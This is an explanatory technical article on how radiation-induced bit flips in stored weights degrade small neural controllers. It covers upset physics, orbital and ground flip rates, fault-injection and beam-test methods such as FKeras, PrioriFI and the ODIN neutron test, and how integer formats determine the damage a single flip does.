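# How Radiation-Induced Bit Flips in Stored Weights Affect Small Neural Networks, and How Size and Architecture Change the Effect

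## How radiation flips stored bits, and what a small neural controller keeps in memory

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs suit its task, and they are then stored in computer memory as bits, each a one or a zero. Energetic particles pass through that memory, far more often in orbit than on the ground, and occasionally a particle flips a bit. The network keeps running with the wrong weight until the memory is corrected or reloaded.

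A small neural controller turns sensor readings into commands for a motor or thruster, usually many times a second, and may take up only a few kilobytes of memory. No person checks a command before the machine acts on it. A flip can leave the output unchanged or push the command to its limit, depending on which bit it hits and on the network around that bit. Engineers therefore want to know how often flips happen, what they do to the machine, and whether a larger or differently connected network loses less performance.

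### From a particle to a flipped bit

Every memory cell stores its bit as an electrical state. In static memory (SRAM), two small circuits hold each other in one of two stable states. In dynamic memory (DRAM), a tiny capacitor is either charged or uncharged. A charged particle that crosses the silicon frees electrons along its track. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the freed charge drifts and diffuses to one terminal of a nearby transistor, builds up there and produces a voltage glitch that flips the stored bit.

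The least charge that flips a cell is its critical charge. Zebrev, Samotaev and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Error Rate in Space*, convert charge to energy at about 22.5 thousand electronvolts per femtocoulomb, which is some 6,200 electrons. They also replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve:

σ = a / (exp(ε/ΔE) − 1)

Here σ is the cell's cross-section, the effective target area it presents to particles. Tests measure it as the number of upsets divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. The cell's physical area is a, ε is the energy deposit that corresponds to the critical charge, and ΔE is the energy the particle deposits. When the particle deposits one fifth of the critical energy, the cross-section is under 1% of the cell's area. Well above the critical energy, the cross-section exceeds the cell's area because a strong strike can also flip neighbouring cells.

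The energy a particle deposits depends on its charge and speed. A slow, highly charged ion ionises densely, so heavy ions in cosmic rays usually flip bits directly. Koontz, Alred and colleagues explain in *The International Space Station Space Radiation Environment* that protons and neutrons mostly flip bits indirectly. They hit a nucleus in or near the cell, and fragments from the collision ionise the material. This is how neutrons, which have no charge, flip bits at ground level.

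A smaller memory cell is a smaller target for radiation, but it also needs less charge to flip. The upset rate per bit can therefore rise or fall from one chip generation to the next, according to an analysis by Zebrev and colleagues.

A soft error is a wrong value in working hardware, and it disappears once the computer writes the correct value again. A single-event upset (SEU) is a soft error that one particle causes by changing the state of a memory cell or circuit node. Xapsos (2023) distinguishes such non-destructive effects from destructive ones such as latch-up, in which a particle opens a path for a large current through the chip that can overheat and ruin the circuit. A stuck bit, a cell that no longer holds one of its two values properly, is an intermediate case. In *Technology Dependence of Stuck Bits and Single Event Upsets*, Söderström, Matana Luza and colleagues irradiated three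 generations of memory chip with protons and saw both stuck bits and ordinary upsets. Reloading a network's weights repairs upsets but not stuck bits.

One strike can also flip several neighbouring bits, which is called a multi-bit upset (MBU). In the simulations for *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) assume that a third of strikes do this. The median strike in their model flips one bit, but rare long bursts raise the mean to 2.65, so the number of flipped bits can be more than twice the number of strikes. Which weights a burst damages depends on the physical layout of the memory. Ma and Bloom assume that the weights entering one neuron are stored side by side, so a burst that crosses from one weight to the next will usually damage two input weights of the same neuron.

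### What a small neural controller stores

Take a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright. Its controller receives two readings, the tilt angle and the rate at which the tilt is changing, and produces one number, the motor command. Between them are three neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, adds a further stored number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice of function, the rectifier (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a neuron with two inputs:

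output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose the tilt is 0.2, its rate of change is −0.1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the bias is zero. The sum is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If a particle strike changes the first weight from 1.5 to 0.5, the sum falls to 0.05, and this neuron contributes a fifth of what it should to the motor command.

Neurons that receive the same inputs and work in parallel form a layer. A neuron's fan-in is the number of inputs it receives. Each of the three middle neurons here has a fan-in of two, and the output neuron that combines their outputs has a fan-in of three. The controller has nine weights and four biases.

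Practical controllers are larger but follow the same pattern. A network with eight sensor inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs has 4,864 weights and 132 biases, just under 5,000 numbers. Designers often store each as a quantised weight, a small integer that the program multiplies by a scale factor when using it. At eight bits each, these numbers take up about 5,000 bytes, or 40,000 bits. The scale factors and program code also take up memory that particles can hit.

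### Why a wrong weight persists

If the robot's controller runs 50 times a second, a flipped bit in a tilt reading may make the motor twitch, but it lasts only a fiftieth of a second because the next reading overwrites it. The computer writes the weights once, when it loads the network, and then reads them at every step. A weight with a flipped bit is therefore used in 180,000 consecutive calculations in the first hour, and it stays wrong until the network is reloaded. Its effect on the command varies with the sensor readings, because the error in the weight is multiplied by the input.

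Spacecraft operators have seen this problem in program code, which, like stored weights, is written once and read often. Sahnow et al., in *On-Orbit Performance of the Far Ultraviolet Spectroscopic Explorer (FUSE) Satellite*, report that particles corrupted the code memory of each detector roughly once every three days. The team could not make these upsets less frequent, so it had the flight computer reload the code whenever the computer detected one. About once a month, a flip hit a more vital part of the memory, and the detector rebooted and shut off its high voltage. In aviation, Airbus attributed a JetBlue aircraft's sudden loss of altitude in October 2025 to a radiation-induced bit flip, and some 6,000 aircraft received software that refreshes the data more often.

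### How many flips to expect

The expected number of flips is a simple product:

expected flips = number of bits × flux × cross-section per bit × time

Flux is the number of particles that cross a square centimetre per day. Flux multiplied by time gives the exposure, the radiation a memory has received since its contents were last correct. Flux multiplied by cross-section gives the upset rate per bit per day, which most measurements report. Real radiation contains particles of many ionising strengths, so a careful calculation adds up this product across all of them, but the upset rate is still proportional to flux and cross-section. *Multiple Cell Upset Partitioning for Simulation of Soft Error Rates in Space* (2017) covers two types of 4-megabit memory on the same satellite, SAC-C. Their effective cross-sections are 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ square centimetres, a ratio of about 4.5, and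 their calculated error rates, 0.85 and 0.19 a day, have the same ratio. The simulated pattern of single and multiple upsets agreed well with the flight record.

The bit error rate, p, is the number of wrong bits divided by the number of stored bits. It gives the probability that any given stored bit is wrong when the network runs. As long as p is small, it equals the upset rate per bit multiplied by the time since the last reload, so it does not depend on the size of the network. A network with twice as many weights collects twice as many flips over the same period, at the same p. Comparisons between large and small networks therefore come out differently depending on whether the experimenter holds p or the number of flips fixed.

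### Upset rates from the ground to deep space

The International Space Station, about 400 kilometres up, has an unusually long record of bit flips. Koontz and colleagues measured 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day in its DRAM behind light shielding and 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ behind four times as much. The extra shielding helped so little because it reduced upsets in one region but increased them elsewhere. In the South Atlantic Anomaly, where trapped protons come close to the Earth, the average eight-year count per computer was about 3,510 behind the light shielding and 1,412 behind the heavier shielding. Everywhere else the count rose from 5,367 to 6,030 with the heavier shielding, because cosmic rays that strike thick material set off showers of secondary particles. The flips also come in clumps, mostly at high latitudes and in the Anomaly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEU Rate Calculation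 Using In-Flight Proton Detection*, likewise report that rates in low Earth orbit fluctuate with the radiation belts and the flight path, so a daily average can mislead about any particular hour.

The SOHO solar observatory flies outside the Earth's protective magnetic field and carries DRAM comparable to the Station's. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO* (2015) reports 0.5 to 1.3 flips a minute in two gigabits of memory, or 3 to 9 × 10⁻⁷ per bit per day, which is four to ten times the Station's rate. During violent solar storms, the flips sometimes overran an eight-bit counter within 15 seconds, which implies more than 1,000 a minute, at least several hundred times the normal rate. On the Station, by contrast, Koontz and colleagues found no observable effect from solar storms. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) uses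 a calculated rate equivalent to 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ per bit per day for the Virtex-5, a reprogrammable chip, in a highly elliptical orbit.

At ground level the rate is thousands of times lower. Yan and colleagues assume 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ flips per bit per nanosecond for SRAM, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit per day. They put the chance of at least one flip in a network of ten million parameters at 10% a month, which is too low by their own figures. With 32-bit weights, their flip rate gives 1.1 expected flips a month, so the chance of at least one is roughly two in three. At aircraft altitude the upset rate can be 300 times the sea-level rate, which would put the same memory at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ flips per bit per day.

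Reactors and particle accelerators have no typical flip rate, because the flux changes enormously with shielding and with distance from the core or beam. Estimates there should start from a local measurement of particles per square centimetre. If the memory has an assumed cross-section of 10⁻¹³ square centimetres per bit, a 40,000-bit controller would average one flip for every 2.5 × 10⁸ particles per square centimetre, regardless of how quickly they arrive. CERN uses such flips to measure radiation. *The CELESTA CubeSat In-Flight Radiation Measurements* describes monitors, built for accelerators and later flown in orbit, that detect radiation through upsets in SRAM chips. Near a reactor, the kind of particle also matters. Slow neutrons flip bits mainly when boron-10 in the chip captures them and releases charged fragments, so a cross-section measured with fast particles may be badly wrong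 for slow neutrons.

The choice of chip can matter as much as where it operates. NASA's *Space Radiation Effects on Electronic Components in Low-Earth Orbit* (1996) gives 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ errors per bit per day for radiation-tolerant parts and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² for radiation-hardened ones. Wagstaff and Bornstein (2009), in *K-means in Space*, list 10⁻⁵ for commercial memory. *SEE data from the APEX Cosmic Ray Upset Experiment* (1995) reports wide variation between individual devices of the same part type on the same satellite, and a large difference between cells storing a one and cells storing a zero. Simulations commonly flip ones and zeros with equal probability, so they may not reflect this difference.

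| Setting and memory | Upsets per bit per day | Time to one expected flip in 40,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ground level, SRAM | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 600 years |
| Aircraft altitude, same SRAM (ground rate × 300) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 2 years |
| Space Station, DRAM | 7.0 to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 to 12 months |
| SOHO, DRAM, outside solar storms | 3 to 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 to 11 weeks |
| Highly elliptical orbit, Virtex-5 (calculated) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 40 days |
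| Low Earth orbit, commercial class | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 days |
| Low Earth orbit, radiation-hardened class | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² | 700 to 70,000 years |

At a round reference rate of 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, slightly above SOHO's normal range, a controller with 5,000 eight-bit weights collects 40,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.04 flips a day, or an average of one every 25 days. The chance of at least one flip in any 25-day period is 63%. Without a reload, the bit error rate reaches 10⁻⁵ after ten days, when the controller has 0.4 expected flips and about a two-in-three chance of having none. Reaching 10⁻² would take about 27 years. Experiments at that rate can show how a network fails, but the rate is far higher than a normal month in orbit would produce.

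### Correcting the memory

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to the data so that the hardware can find and repair errors. SECDED is an ECC that corrects one wrong bit in a word of memory and detects two. Scrubbing reads memory at intervals, corrects errors and writes the right values back. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) keeps three copies of the data and takes the majority value.

These methods shorten the time term in the exposure formula, and their intervals vary widely. The Space Station's computers build SECDED into the DRAM refresh cycle, so a wrong bit survives for less than ten microseconds. SOHO's recorder takes 29 minutes to cycle through its full memory. It also spreads each 16-bit word over 16 chips, one bit per chip, so that a burst within one chip cannot put two errors into the same word. Small satellites often have none of these protections. The commodity memory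 they carry typically lacks ECC, as Ma and Bloom point out, so errors accumulate in the weights until the computer reloads a clean copy.

### Early experiments

Engineers began exposing neural hardware to radiation in the 1990s. In *Robustness against SEU of an artificial neural network space application*, Assoum, Radi and colleagues (1996) tested a network that detects whistlers, a type of very-low-frequency radio wave in the space around the Earth. They ran it on a dedicated neural chip called LNeuro, simulated upsets in software, and exposed the hardware to a beam of heavy ions. Both tests suggested that the network was fault tolerant. In *Radiation Behavior of Analog Neural Network Chip*, Daud, Zee and colleagues (1996) compared analog neural chips on the STRV-1b satellite, launched in June 1994, with identical chips irradiated on the ground, and noted three failure mechanisms.

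Kiri Wagstaff and Benjamin Bornstein of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later tested two learning algorithms, k-means clustering and the support vector machine, in *How Much Memory Radiation Protection Do Onboard Machine Learning Algorithms Require?* Neither is a neural network. Their simulator, BITFLIPS, runs a program inside a software model of a processor and flips bits in the data structures the experimenter selects. K-means clustering sorts items into groups by repeatedly recomputing each group's average. The support vector machine is a classifier that, like a neural controller, is trained on the ground and then runs from a fixed stored model.

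The two algorithms had opposite weak points. In clustering, errors in the input data stayed and affected every pass, whereas the group averages could recover because the program recomputes them each time. The classifier reads each data item only once, so its input data was the least sensitive part of memory, and errors accumulated in the stored model. How the program used memory mattered more than the amount. In clustering the satellite image, the list assigning pixels to groups took up 6,400 bytes but tolerated flips better than the 88 bytes of group averages. The classifier results come from ten trials with one trained model of each type, which is too little for fine comparisons, but the contrast between data and model follows directly from how the programs use memory.

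Wagstaff and Bornstein also found that simpler variants tolerated more radiation. A Gaussian classifier was the most accurate at low radiation rates, with 68% of test items correct against 59% for a linear one, but it lost its lead quickly as the rate rose. They attributed this to its running time, which was about ten times longer and gave particles more time to strike. Because this explanation concerns exposure per run rather than the model's structure, it provides little evidence about whether each flip does more damage in a more complex network.

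In their simulations, performance on small data sets did not degrade until the upset rate was eight or nine orders of magnitude above that of low Earth orbit, even with commercial memory. *K-means in Space* had put the damage threshold within a factor of ten of the commercial rate, but the later paper traced that estimate to a faulty unit conversion. The corrected margin does not transfer to a neural controller, because the simulations counted only the flips that occur while one analysis runs, whereas a controller's weights stay in memory and collect flips between runs. If a run takes one second, a margin of 10⁸ corresponds to 10⁸ seconds of exposure in orbit, which the stored weights would reach in about three years. If the run is shorter, they would reach the limit sooner.

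Later work on satellite machine learning rarely addressed the question. In *Machine Learning in Space*, Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers on onboard applications, nearly all published between 2018 and 2023. Twenty-nine never mentioned radiation, and only three proposed a way to make the models more robust to the space environment.

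## How fault-injection and beam experiments measure the damage

A small controller in orbit may go weeks or months without a bit flip, and when one happens, nobody knows which weight it hit. Researchers therefore produce the errors themselves to measure the damage. In fault injection, they flip bits in a program or a working chip. In a beam test, they put the chip in the beam of a particle accelerator, which can flip bits about a billion times faster than natural radiation does at ground level.

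### A software campaign, step by step

The experimenter trains the network, usually with 32-bit numbers, and then converts its weights to the format the finished device will use. If the device stores eight-bit integers, each weight has only eight bits to flip, so flipping bits in the training copy is a poor test of how flips in the device's memory would affect the network.

The experimenter next runs the undamaged network through a fixed test and saves the results as a reference. An image classifier gets a set of labelled pictures. A controller gets simulated runs of its machine, always from the same starting positions. Then the following loop begins:

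1. Choose one or more bits among the stored weights and biases.
2. Invert them.
3. Run the whole test and compare the results with the reference.
4. Record which bits flipped and how much performance fell.
5. Restore the original weights and start again.

Without the restoring step, errors from earlier trials would pile up. Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025), in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, reset their network for detecting faults in satellite data after every trial and ran ten trials for each of three random seeds. Saving the location of every flip lets other researchers repeat the same faults on another network, which *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) treats as essential for comparison. The experimenter must also decide whether a wrong weight lasts for one image, a batch or the whole test. The whole test is the realistic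 choice for weights that a device rarely reloads.

Greco and colleagues score the damage using only the samples that the intact network classified correctly, and report the share that the damaged network gets wrong. Plain accuracy also includes the samples that the intact network got wrong, so a flip can occasionally raise it.

Software fault injection is inexpensive and lets the experimenter choose which bit to flip. According to Greco and colleagues, bit flips are a fair model of errors in main memory but a less realistic one of faults in a processor's computing cores or control logic. Software injection is therefore well suited to studying the effect of a wrong stored weight, but it cannot give the failure rate of a whole computer.

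### One flip, a fixed number, or a bit error rate

A fault model is the rule for choosing which bits to flip. In the single-flip model, each trial changes one bit, and the trials together estimate the chance that a random flip does harm. This model suits a device that reloads its weights often enough that they rarely contain two flips at once.

Some experimenters instead flip a fixed number of bits per trial. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) did this in *FKeras* for ECON-T, a chip meant to compress detector data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They expected one flip every 15 seconds and a reload every four hours, or 960 flips between reloads. The medium-sized version of the network has 12,720 weight bits, so about 7.5% of them would be wrong just before a reload. The average over the four hours is half that.

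The third common rule flips each stored bit independently with probability p, the bit error rate. A network with M bits then has pM flips on average, but the number varies from trial to trial, and the chance of no flips is about e^(−pM). When pM is 960, the number of flips is usually within a few per cent of the average, so flipping a fixed number of bits gives nearly the same result. When pM is 0.4, about two-thirds of trials contain no flips, whereas every trial in a single-flip campaign contains one.

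The choice of model can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose that 2% of single flips ruin a small network with 40,000 bits, and only 0.5% ruin a large one with 400,000 bits. If flips do not interact, the chance of failure is:

| Fault model | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| One flip | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ten flips | 18% | 5% |
| Bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ | 0.8% | 2% |

A single flip is a quarter as likely to cause a failure in the large network as in the small one, but at the same bit error rate the large network is 2.5 times as likely to fail because it collects ten times as many flips. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons is incomplete. Converting between them requires the number of stored bits and an assumption about how flips combine. Two flips in the same neuron can partly cancel or make each other worse, so the conversion becomes unreliable when there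 are many flips.

An injection rate given as a percentage can be ambiguous. Greco and colleagues used a rate of 10% in every layer in their bit-flip trials. That could mean one flipped bit in each of 10% of the 32-bit values, which is about 0.3% of the bits, or it could mean 10% of all the bits, which is about 32 times as many flips.

A single strike can flip several bits. A 40,000-bit controller with p = 10⁻⁵ has 0.4 expected flips, but at Ma and Bloom's average of 2.65 flips per strike, these come from only 0.15 expected strikes. The chance that its memory is clean is therefore 86%, compared with 67% with independent flips, while a controller that does get hit is more likely to have several wrong bits close together. A fault-injection campaign that scatters the same number of flips at random therefore damages more networks, but damages each one less.

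### How many flips to try

Testing every bit is often too slow, so experimenters test a random sample. Leveugle and colleagues gave the usual formula for its size in 2009, and Göğebakan, Magliano and colleagues (2024), in *SpikingJET*, set out its terms:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²q(1 − q)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, and e is the margin of error. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. The share of faults that do harm is q. Experimenters don't know q in advance, so they set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

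For a network with 1.63 million weight bits, a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, t²q(1 − q) is 2.58² × 0.25 = 1.664, and e²(N − 1) is 163. The second divided by the first is about 98, so n is 1,630,000 / (1 + 98), or about 16,500 flips. A larger network needs hardly any more, because n never exceeds 1.664 / 0.0001 = 16,640. Göğebakan and colleagues injected between 15,944 and 16,578 faults into each of three networks, which took between one and five hours per network. Their faults were stuck bits rather than flips, but the formula is the same.

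Sampling is pointless for a very small network. A pole-balancing controller with 23 nine-bit weights has 207 possible single flips, and the formula gives a sample of 205. Testing all 207 removes the sampling error. Testing all 21,321 pairs of flips is also manageable, but ECON-T has far too many possible sets of 960 flips to test them all. Weng and colleagues therefore drew 14,000 random sets for a margin of error of 1% at 98% confidence, slightly more than the 13,600 that the formula gives.

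The sample estimates the share of faults that do harm across the whole network. Its estimates for individual layers or bit positions are less precise, and it may miss the worst faults. If ten bits out of 1.63 million are fatal, a sample of 16,500 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

### Finding the harmful bits first

Designers need to know which bits do the most harm when flipped so that they can protect them. Weng and colleagues flipped every weight bit of three ECON-T networks, one at a time, and ran each damaged network on 20,000 inputs. They called a bit sensitive if flipping it raised the network's average error. In the smallest network, 100% of the bits were sensitive, compared with 63.5% in the medium one and 6.5% in the largest. In an image classifier, 82.7% were sensitive, but this figure is not comparable with the others because a bit counted as sensitive if flipping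 it caused even one new misclassification among 8,313 pictures.

Such exhaustive tests provide an answer key for quicker methods. FKeras, the tool that Weng and colleagues built, estimates sensitivity from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by roughly

gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the slope of the loss and h is its curvature. Training stops near a point where the slope is close to zero, so the curvature largely determines the damage. For a network with many weights, the curvatures form a square table called the Hessian. The medium ECON-T network has 2,120 weights, so its table would have about 4.5 million entries. FKeras avoids building it and finds only the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply. It then gives the weights the scores

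score = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · θ)vᵢ

where θ is the list of weights, vᵢ is one of the steep directions and λᵢ is the curvature along it. The tool ranks the most significant bit of every weight by this score, then the second most significant bit of every weight, and so on.

A flipped bit can change a weight by a large amount, so a formula for small changes gives only a rough guide. On the medium network, the Hessian ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the exhaustive results, where 1 would be perfect. Ranking bits only from most to least significant gave 0.57, so bit position accounts for much of the method's success. Curvature helps more with finding the most sensitive bits. To cover the top 1%, the Hessian ranking had to go through about 18% of all bits, compared with about 41% for BinFI, an older method that searches within each value for the boundary between harmful and harmless bits.

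BinFI assumes that flipping a more significant bit always does at least as much harm as flipping a less significant one. On the medium network, this assumption caused it to miss 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits. In *PrioriFI*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025) found many exceptions to the rule and traced them to later operations in the network, such as the rectifier, that hide an error.

A neuron with one input of 1 and a weight of 0.5 shows how this happens. In ECON-T's six-bit format, the top bit of a weight is worth −2 and the next bit is worth +1. Flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into −1.5. The rectifier replaces the negative sum with zero, so the output falls from 0.5 to 0. Flipping the next bit turns the weight into 1.5 and raises the output by 1.0, so the less significant bit does twice as much damage.

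PrioriFI starts with the Hessian ranking and revises it during the campaign, using the results of earlier flips to choose the next bit. Weng and colleagues measured how quickly it found half of the sensitive bits. In the large ECON-T network, PrioriFI was 37.5 times as fast as random flipping, while the Hessian ranking alone was 22.7 times as fast. In an image classifier, PrioriFI was slightly slower than the Hessian ranking, at 6.7 times the speed of random flipping compared with 7.0. Weng and colleagues also scored how consistently the bit-order rule held in three networks, on a scale from −1 (never) to +1 (always), and got 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. The rule holds more often than not, so it is a reasonable order to start with, but it doesn't justify leaving lower bits untested. Kastner Research Group's *PrioriFI @ ASPLOS’26* (2026) gives the same warning to designers of fault-injection tools.

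Another way to save time is to compute less in each trial. Meza, Weng and colleagues (2025) divide the network into slices and save the normal output of each. Their tool, SliceFI, recalculates only the slice that contains the flipped bit and estimates the harm from how much that slice's output differs from the saved one. It does not track the error to the network's final output, so it does not account for later layers that might remove the error.

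Random sampling is poor at finding individual sensitive bits. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues proposed it in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* for image networks too large to test completely. When Weng and colleagues used one version of the method to look for sensitive bits, it missed 35% of them in the large ECON-T network and 76% in the image classifier. Sampling can still estimate a failure rate accurately, even when it leaves most of the harmful bits unexamined.

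### Emulation in hardware and tests in a beam

In hardware emulation, the network runs on a real chip while a host computer changes bits in it. The chip is often an FPGA, whose circuits are set by loading a configuration file. In *Improving Radiation Tolerance for Neuromorphic Processors* (Nijsink, 2025), the host picks a random row of the weight memory, reads it, inverts one random bit and writes the row back. Reusing the random seed repeats the same flips, so Nijsink could compare two versions of a system under identical damage.

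Emulation can also inject faults into parts of the hardware that a software model doesn't represent. An FPGA's configuration memory determines how its circuits connect, so a flip there can break the calculation itself in a way that no change to a weight would reproduce. Many FPGAs store this configuration in SRAM, which radiation upsets easily, while others use flash memory, which is much more resistant. A flip in control logic may freeze the chip or send a correct result to the wrong place.

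An emulation campaign still contains only the faults that the experimenter thought to include. A beam strikes everything in its path and produces bursts, stuck bits and crashes in proportions determined by the hardware. However, the experimenter cannot aim the beam at a chosen weight, and learns which bits flipped only by reading the memory afterwards. Beam time is also scarce. Nijsink had 48 hours.

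### The ODIN neutron test

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues used a beam test to set the flip rate for a longer emulation. They tested ODIN, an open-source processor for spiking neural networks, in which neurons accumulate input and send a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. The network had 256 inputs and ten output neurons and recognised handwritten digits with about 82% accuracy.

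They put ODIN on a flash-based FPGA so that neutrons would be unlikely to alter the circuit, and used triple modular redundancy to protect the logic that communicated with the host. Nijsink lists freezes, lost communication and clock failures among the possible faults but excludes them from the study. The test therefore measures only damage to the neural processor, so a complete device would fail more often.

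The beam delivered 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre in seven hours and ten minutes. At sea level in New York, the same exposure would take about a million years. Comparing the weight memory before and after each run revealed 492 flipped bits, which gives a cross-section of

492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

for the whole weight memory of 262,144 bits, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. This figure comes from runs with ODIN's learning function switched off, because learning also changes weights and would have looked like radiation damage.

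The network used only 10,240 of those bits, or 3.9%, so about 19 of the 492 flips would have landed in memory that affected the output, or roughly one per 20-minute run. Accuracy stayed stable in these runs, but this is weak evidence of robustness because there were so few relevant flips.

To study longer exposures, Nijsink and colleagues injected flips into the FPGA at the rate they had measured in the beam. They simulated 20, 40 or 120 hours of beam exposure and tested the network on 10,000 images after each period. At about three relevant flips an hour, 120 hours adds about 360 flips, or 3.5% of the bits in use. In 45 simulations that ran to 840 hours, networks that continued learning tended to be more accurate late in the exposure than those that did not, although both could lose accuracy early on.

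In two of six four-hour beam runs, all with learning switched on, accuracy fell suddenly and steeply, whereas in the simulated networks it declined gradually. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that the sudden drops came from faults outside the weight memory, which their injection campaign did not include. Calibrating the flip rate made the simulation realistic for flips in stored weights, but the omitted faults may matter more.

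### Checking simulated faults against radiation

Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021) compared fault injection and beam exposure on the same networks in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*. They first exposed a DRAM chip filled with known test patterns to neutrons for about 45 hours. They found single flips, stuck bits and block errors, in which up to 2,048 neighbouring addresses went wrong together. Their cross-sections imply about 43 single flips for every block error across the whole chip.

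They then stored the weights of LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 61,470 parameters, in the same type of chip and put it in the beam. They tested weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers. Only 58% of the runs finished, because stray neutrons also reached the electronics that controlled the test. Accuracy differed from the expected value in ten runs, 6.4% of the total. Four of the six faulty runs that finished had block errors, even though single flips are far more common.

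Matana Luza and colleagues also wrote a software emulator that injected the three fault types at the measured rates and at random moments. With single flips at the beam's rate, one of 50 runs of the floating-point network lost accuracy, compared with one of 17 finished runs in the beam. These figures are compatible, but one faulty run in 17 could reflect a true rate anywhere from under 1% to more than 25%. The emulator also reproduced particular failures, which is better evidence that it matches the beam. Replaying a recorded block error made the 16-bit network output only zeros, as it had in the beam. Other block errors made the floating-point network output invalid numbers, which had also happened in the beam.

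Faults in the weights did not explain some of the failures. In one run, the network calculated the right digit but the program reported a different one, probably because of an error in a register or another memory chip.

The 8-bit version lost no accuracy in any beam run, but this does not measure its robustness per flip. It used less than a third of the floating-point version's memory and finished sooner, so its expected number of flips per thousand images was only 0.08, against 0.84 for the floating-point version. When the emulator raised all rates a hundredfold, the floating-point network received 84 flips per run and the 8-bit network eight. The ranking of the formats depended on which memory the neutrons could reach. In an earlier test by the same team, the beam also hit the memory that held intermediate results and other program data, and the 8-bit version was affected most.

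### Mean, median and worst case

Most flips have little or no effect, but a few ruin the network's accuracy. In *FKeras*, Weng and colleagues measured the error from all single flips in the medium ECON-T network and found that the most significant bits, which make up one sixth of its memory, account for 71% of that error. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* reports that one wrong bit can reduce accuracy by more than 10%, and by up to 99%.

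An average hides this. If 990 of 1,000 flips have no effect on a network with 99% accuracy and the other ten reduce its accuracy to 10%, the mean is 98.1%. Another network that loses 0.9 points on every flip has the same mean. If each network controlled a machine, the second would control it slightly worse after any flip, while the first would be unaffected by 99 flips in 100 but crash the machine after the other. The first network's median accuracy would stay at 99% even if almost half of all flips reduced it to 10%. Göğebakan and colleagues average over bit positions when they compare layers, so their layer results cannot reveal a single dangerous bit.

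The timing of a fault can also distort the figures. In beam runs by Matana Luza and colleagues, one floating-point network scored 20% after its first wrong answer at image 120, and another scored 84% after its first at image 1,384. Much of the difference may come from when the fault struck. Injecting the fault before the test begins removes this effect.

The worst case is exact only if the experimenter has tried every possible fault, as with the 207 flips of the pole-balancing controller. In a random sample, the worst result found may not be the worst possible, and it tends to get worse as the sample grows. A more useful measure for a machine is the share of flips that push its performance below an acceptable limit, reported with the worst result and the number of trials.

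Engineers can convert that share into a failure rate in service. If ten of a controller's 40,000 bits are fatal, and each flips at the reference rate of 10⁻⁶ per day, a satellite would have a fatal flip about once every 270 years. An operator with a thousand such satellites would lose control of one about every 100 days.

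## What one flipped bit does to a weight in each number format

The number format used to store a controller's weights largely determines which bit flips make the controller fail. In 32-bit floating point, flipping one bit can change 0.5 to 0.50000006 or to 1.7 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit. In an eight-bit integer, the worst flip changes a weight by about half of the representable range.

### Two's-complement integers

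Nearly all computers store whole numbers in two's complement. Each bit has a fixed value, and the number is the sum of the values of the bits that are one. The top bit, called the sign bit, has a negative value. In eight bits, 40 looks like this:

| Bit | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

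If a particle flips bit 7, 40 becomes −128 + 32 + 8 = −88. If it flips bit 0, 40 becomes 41. A flip changes the weight by the value of the flipped bit, whatever the weight was before, so the relative change is largest for small weights. For example, a sign-bit flip turns 3 into −125 and −3 into 125.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, work out the expected damage when every bit flips independently with probability p, the bit error rate. Take bit k of a weight with B bits. With probability 1 − p it contributes no error, and with probability p it contributes an error of plus or minus 2^k. The variance of that error, its average squared distance from its mean, is p(1−p)(2^k)², or p(1−p)4^k. Because the bits flip independently, their variances add up:

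p(1−p)(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(B−1)) = p(1−p)(4^B − 1)/3

At eight bits, the sum in brackets is 21,845. The sign bit contributes 4⁷ = 16,384, or 75%. Bit 6 contributes 18.75%, and the other six bits together contribute 6.25%.

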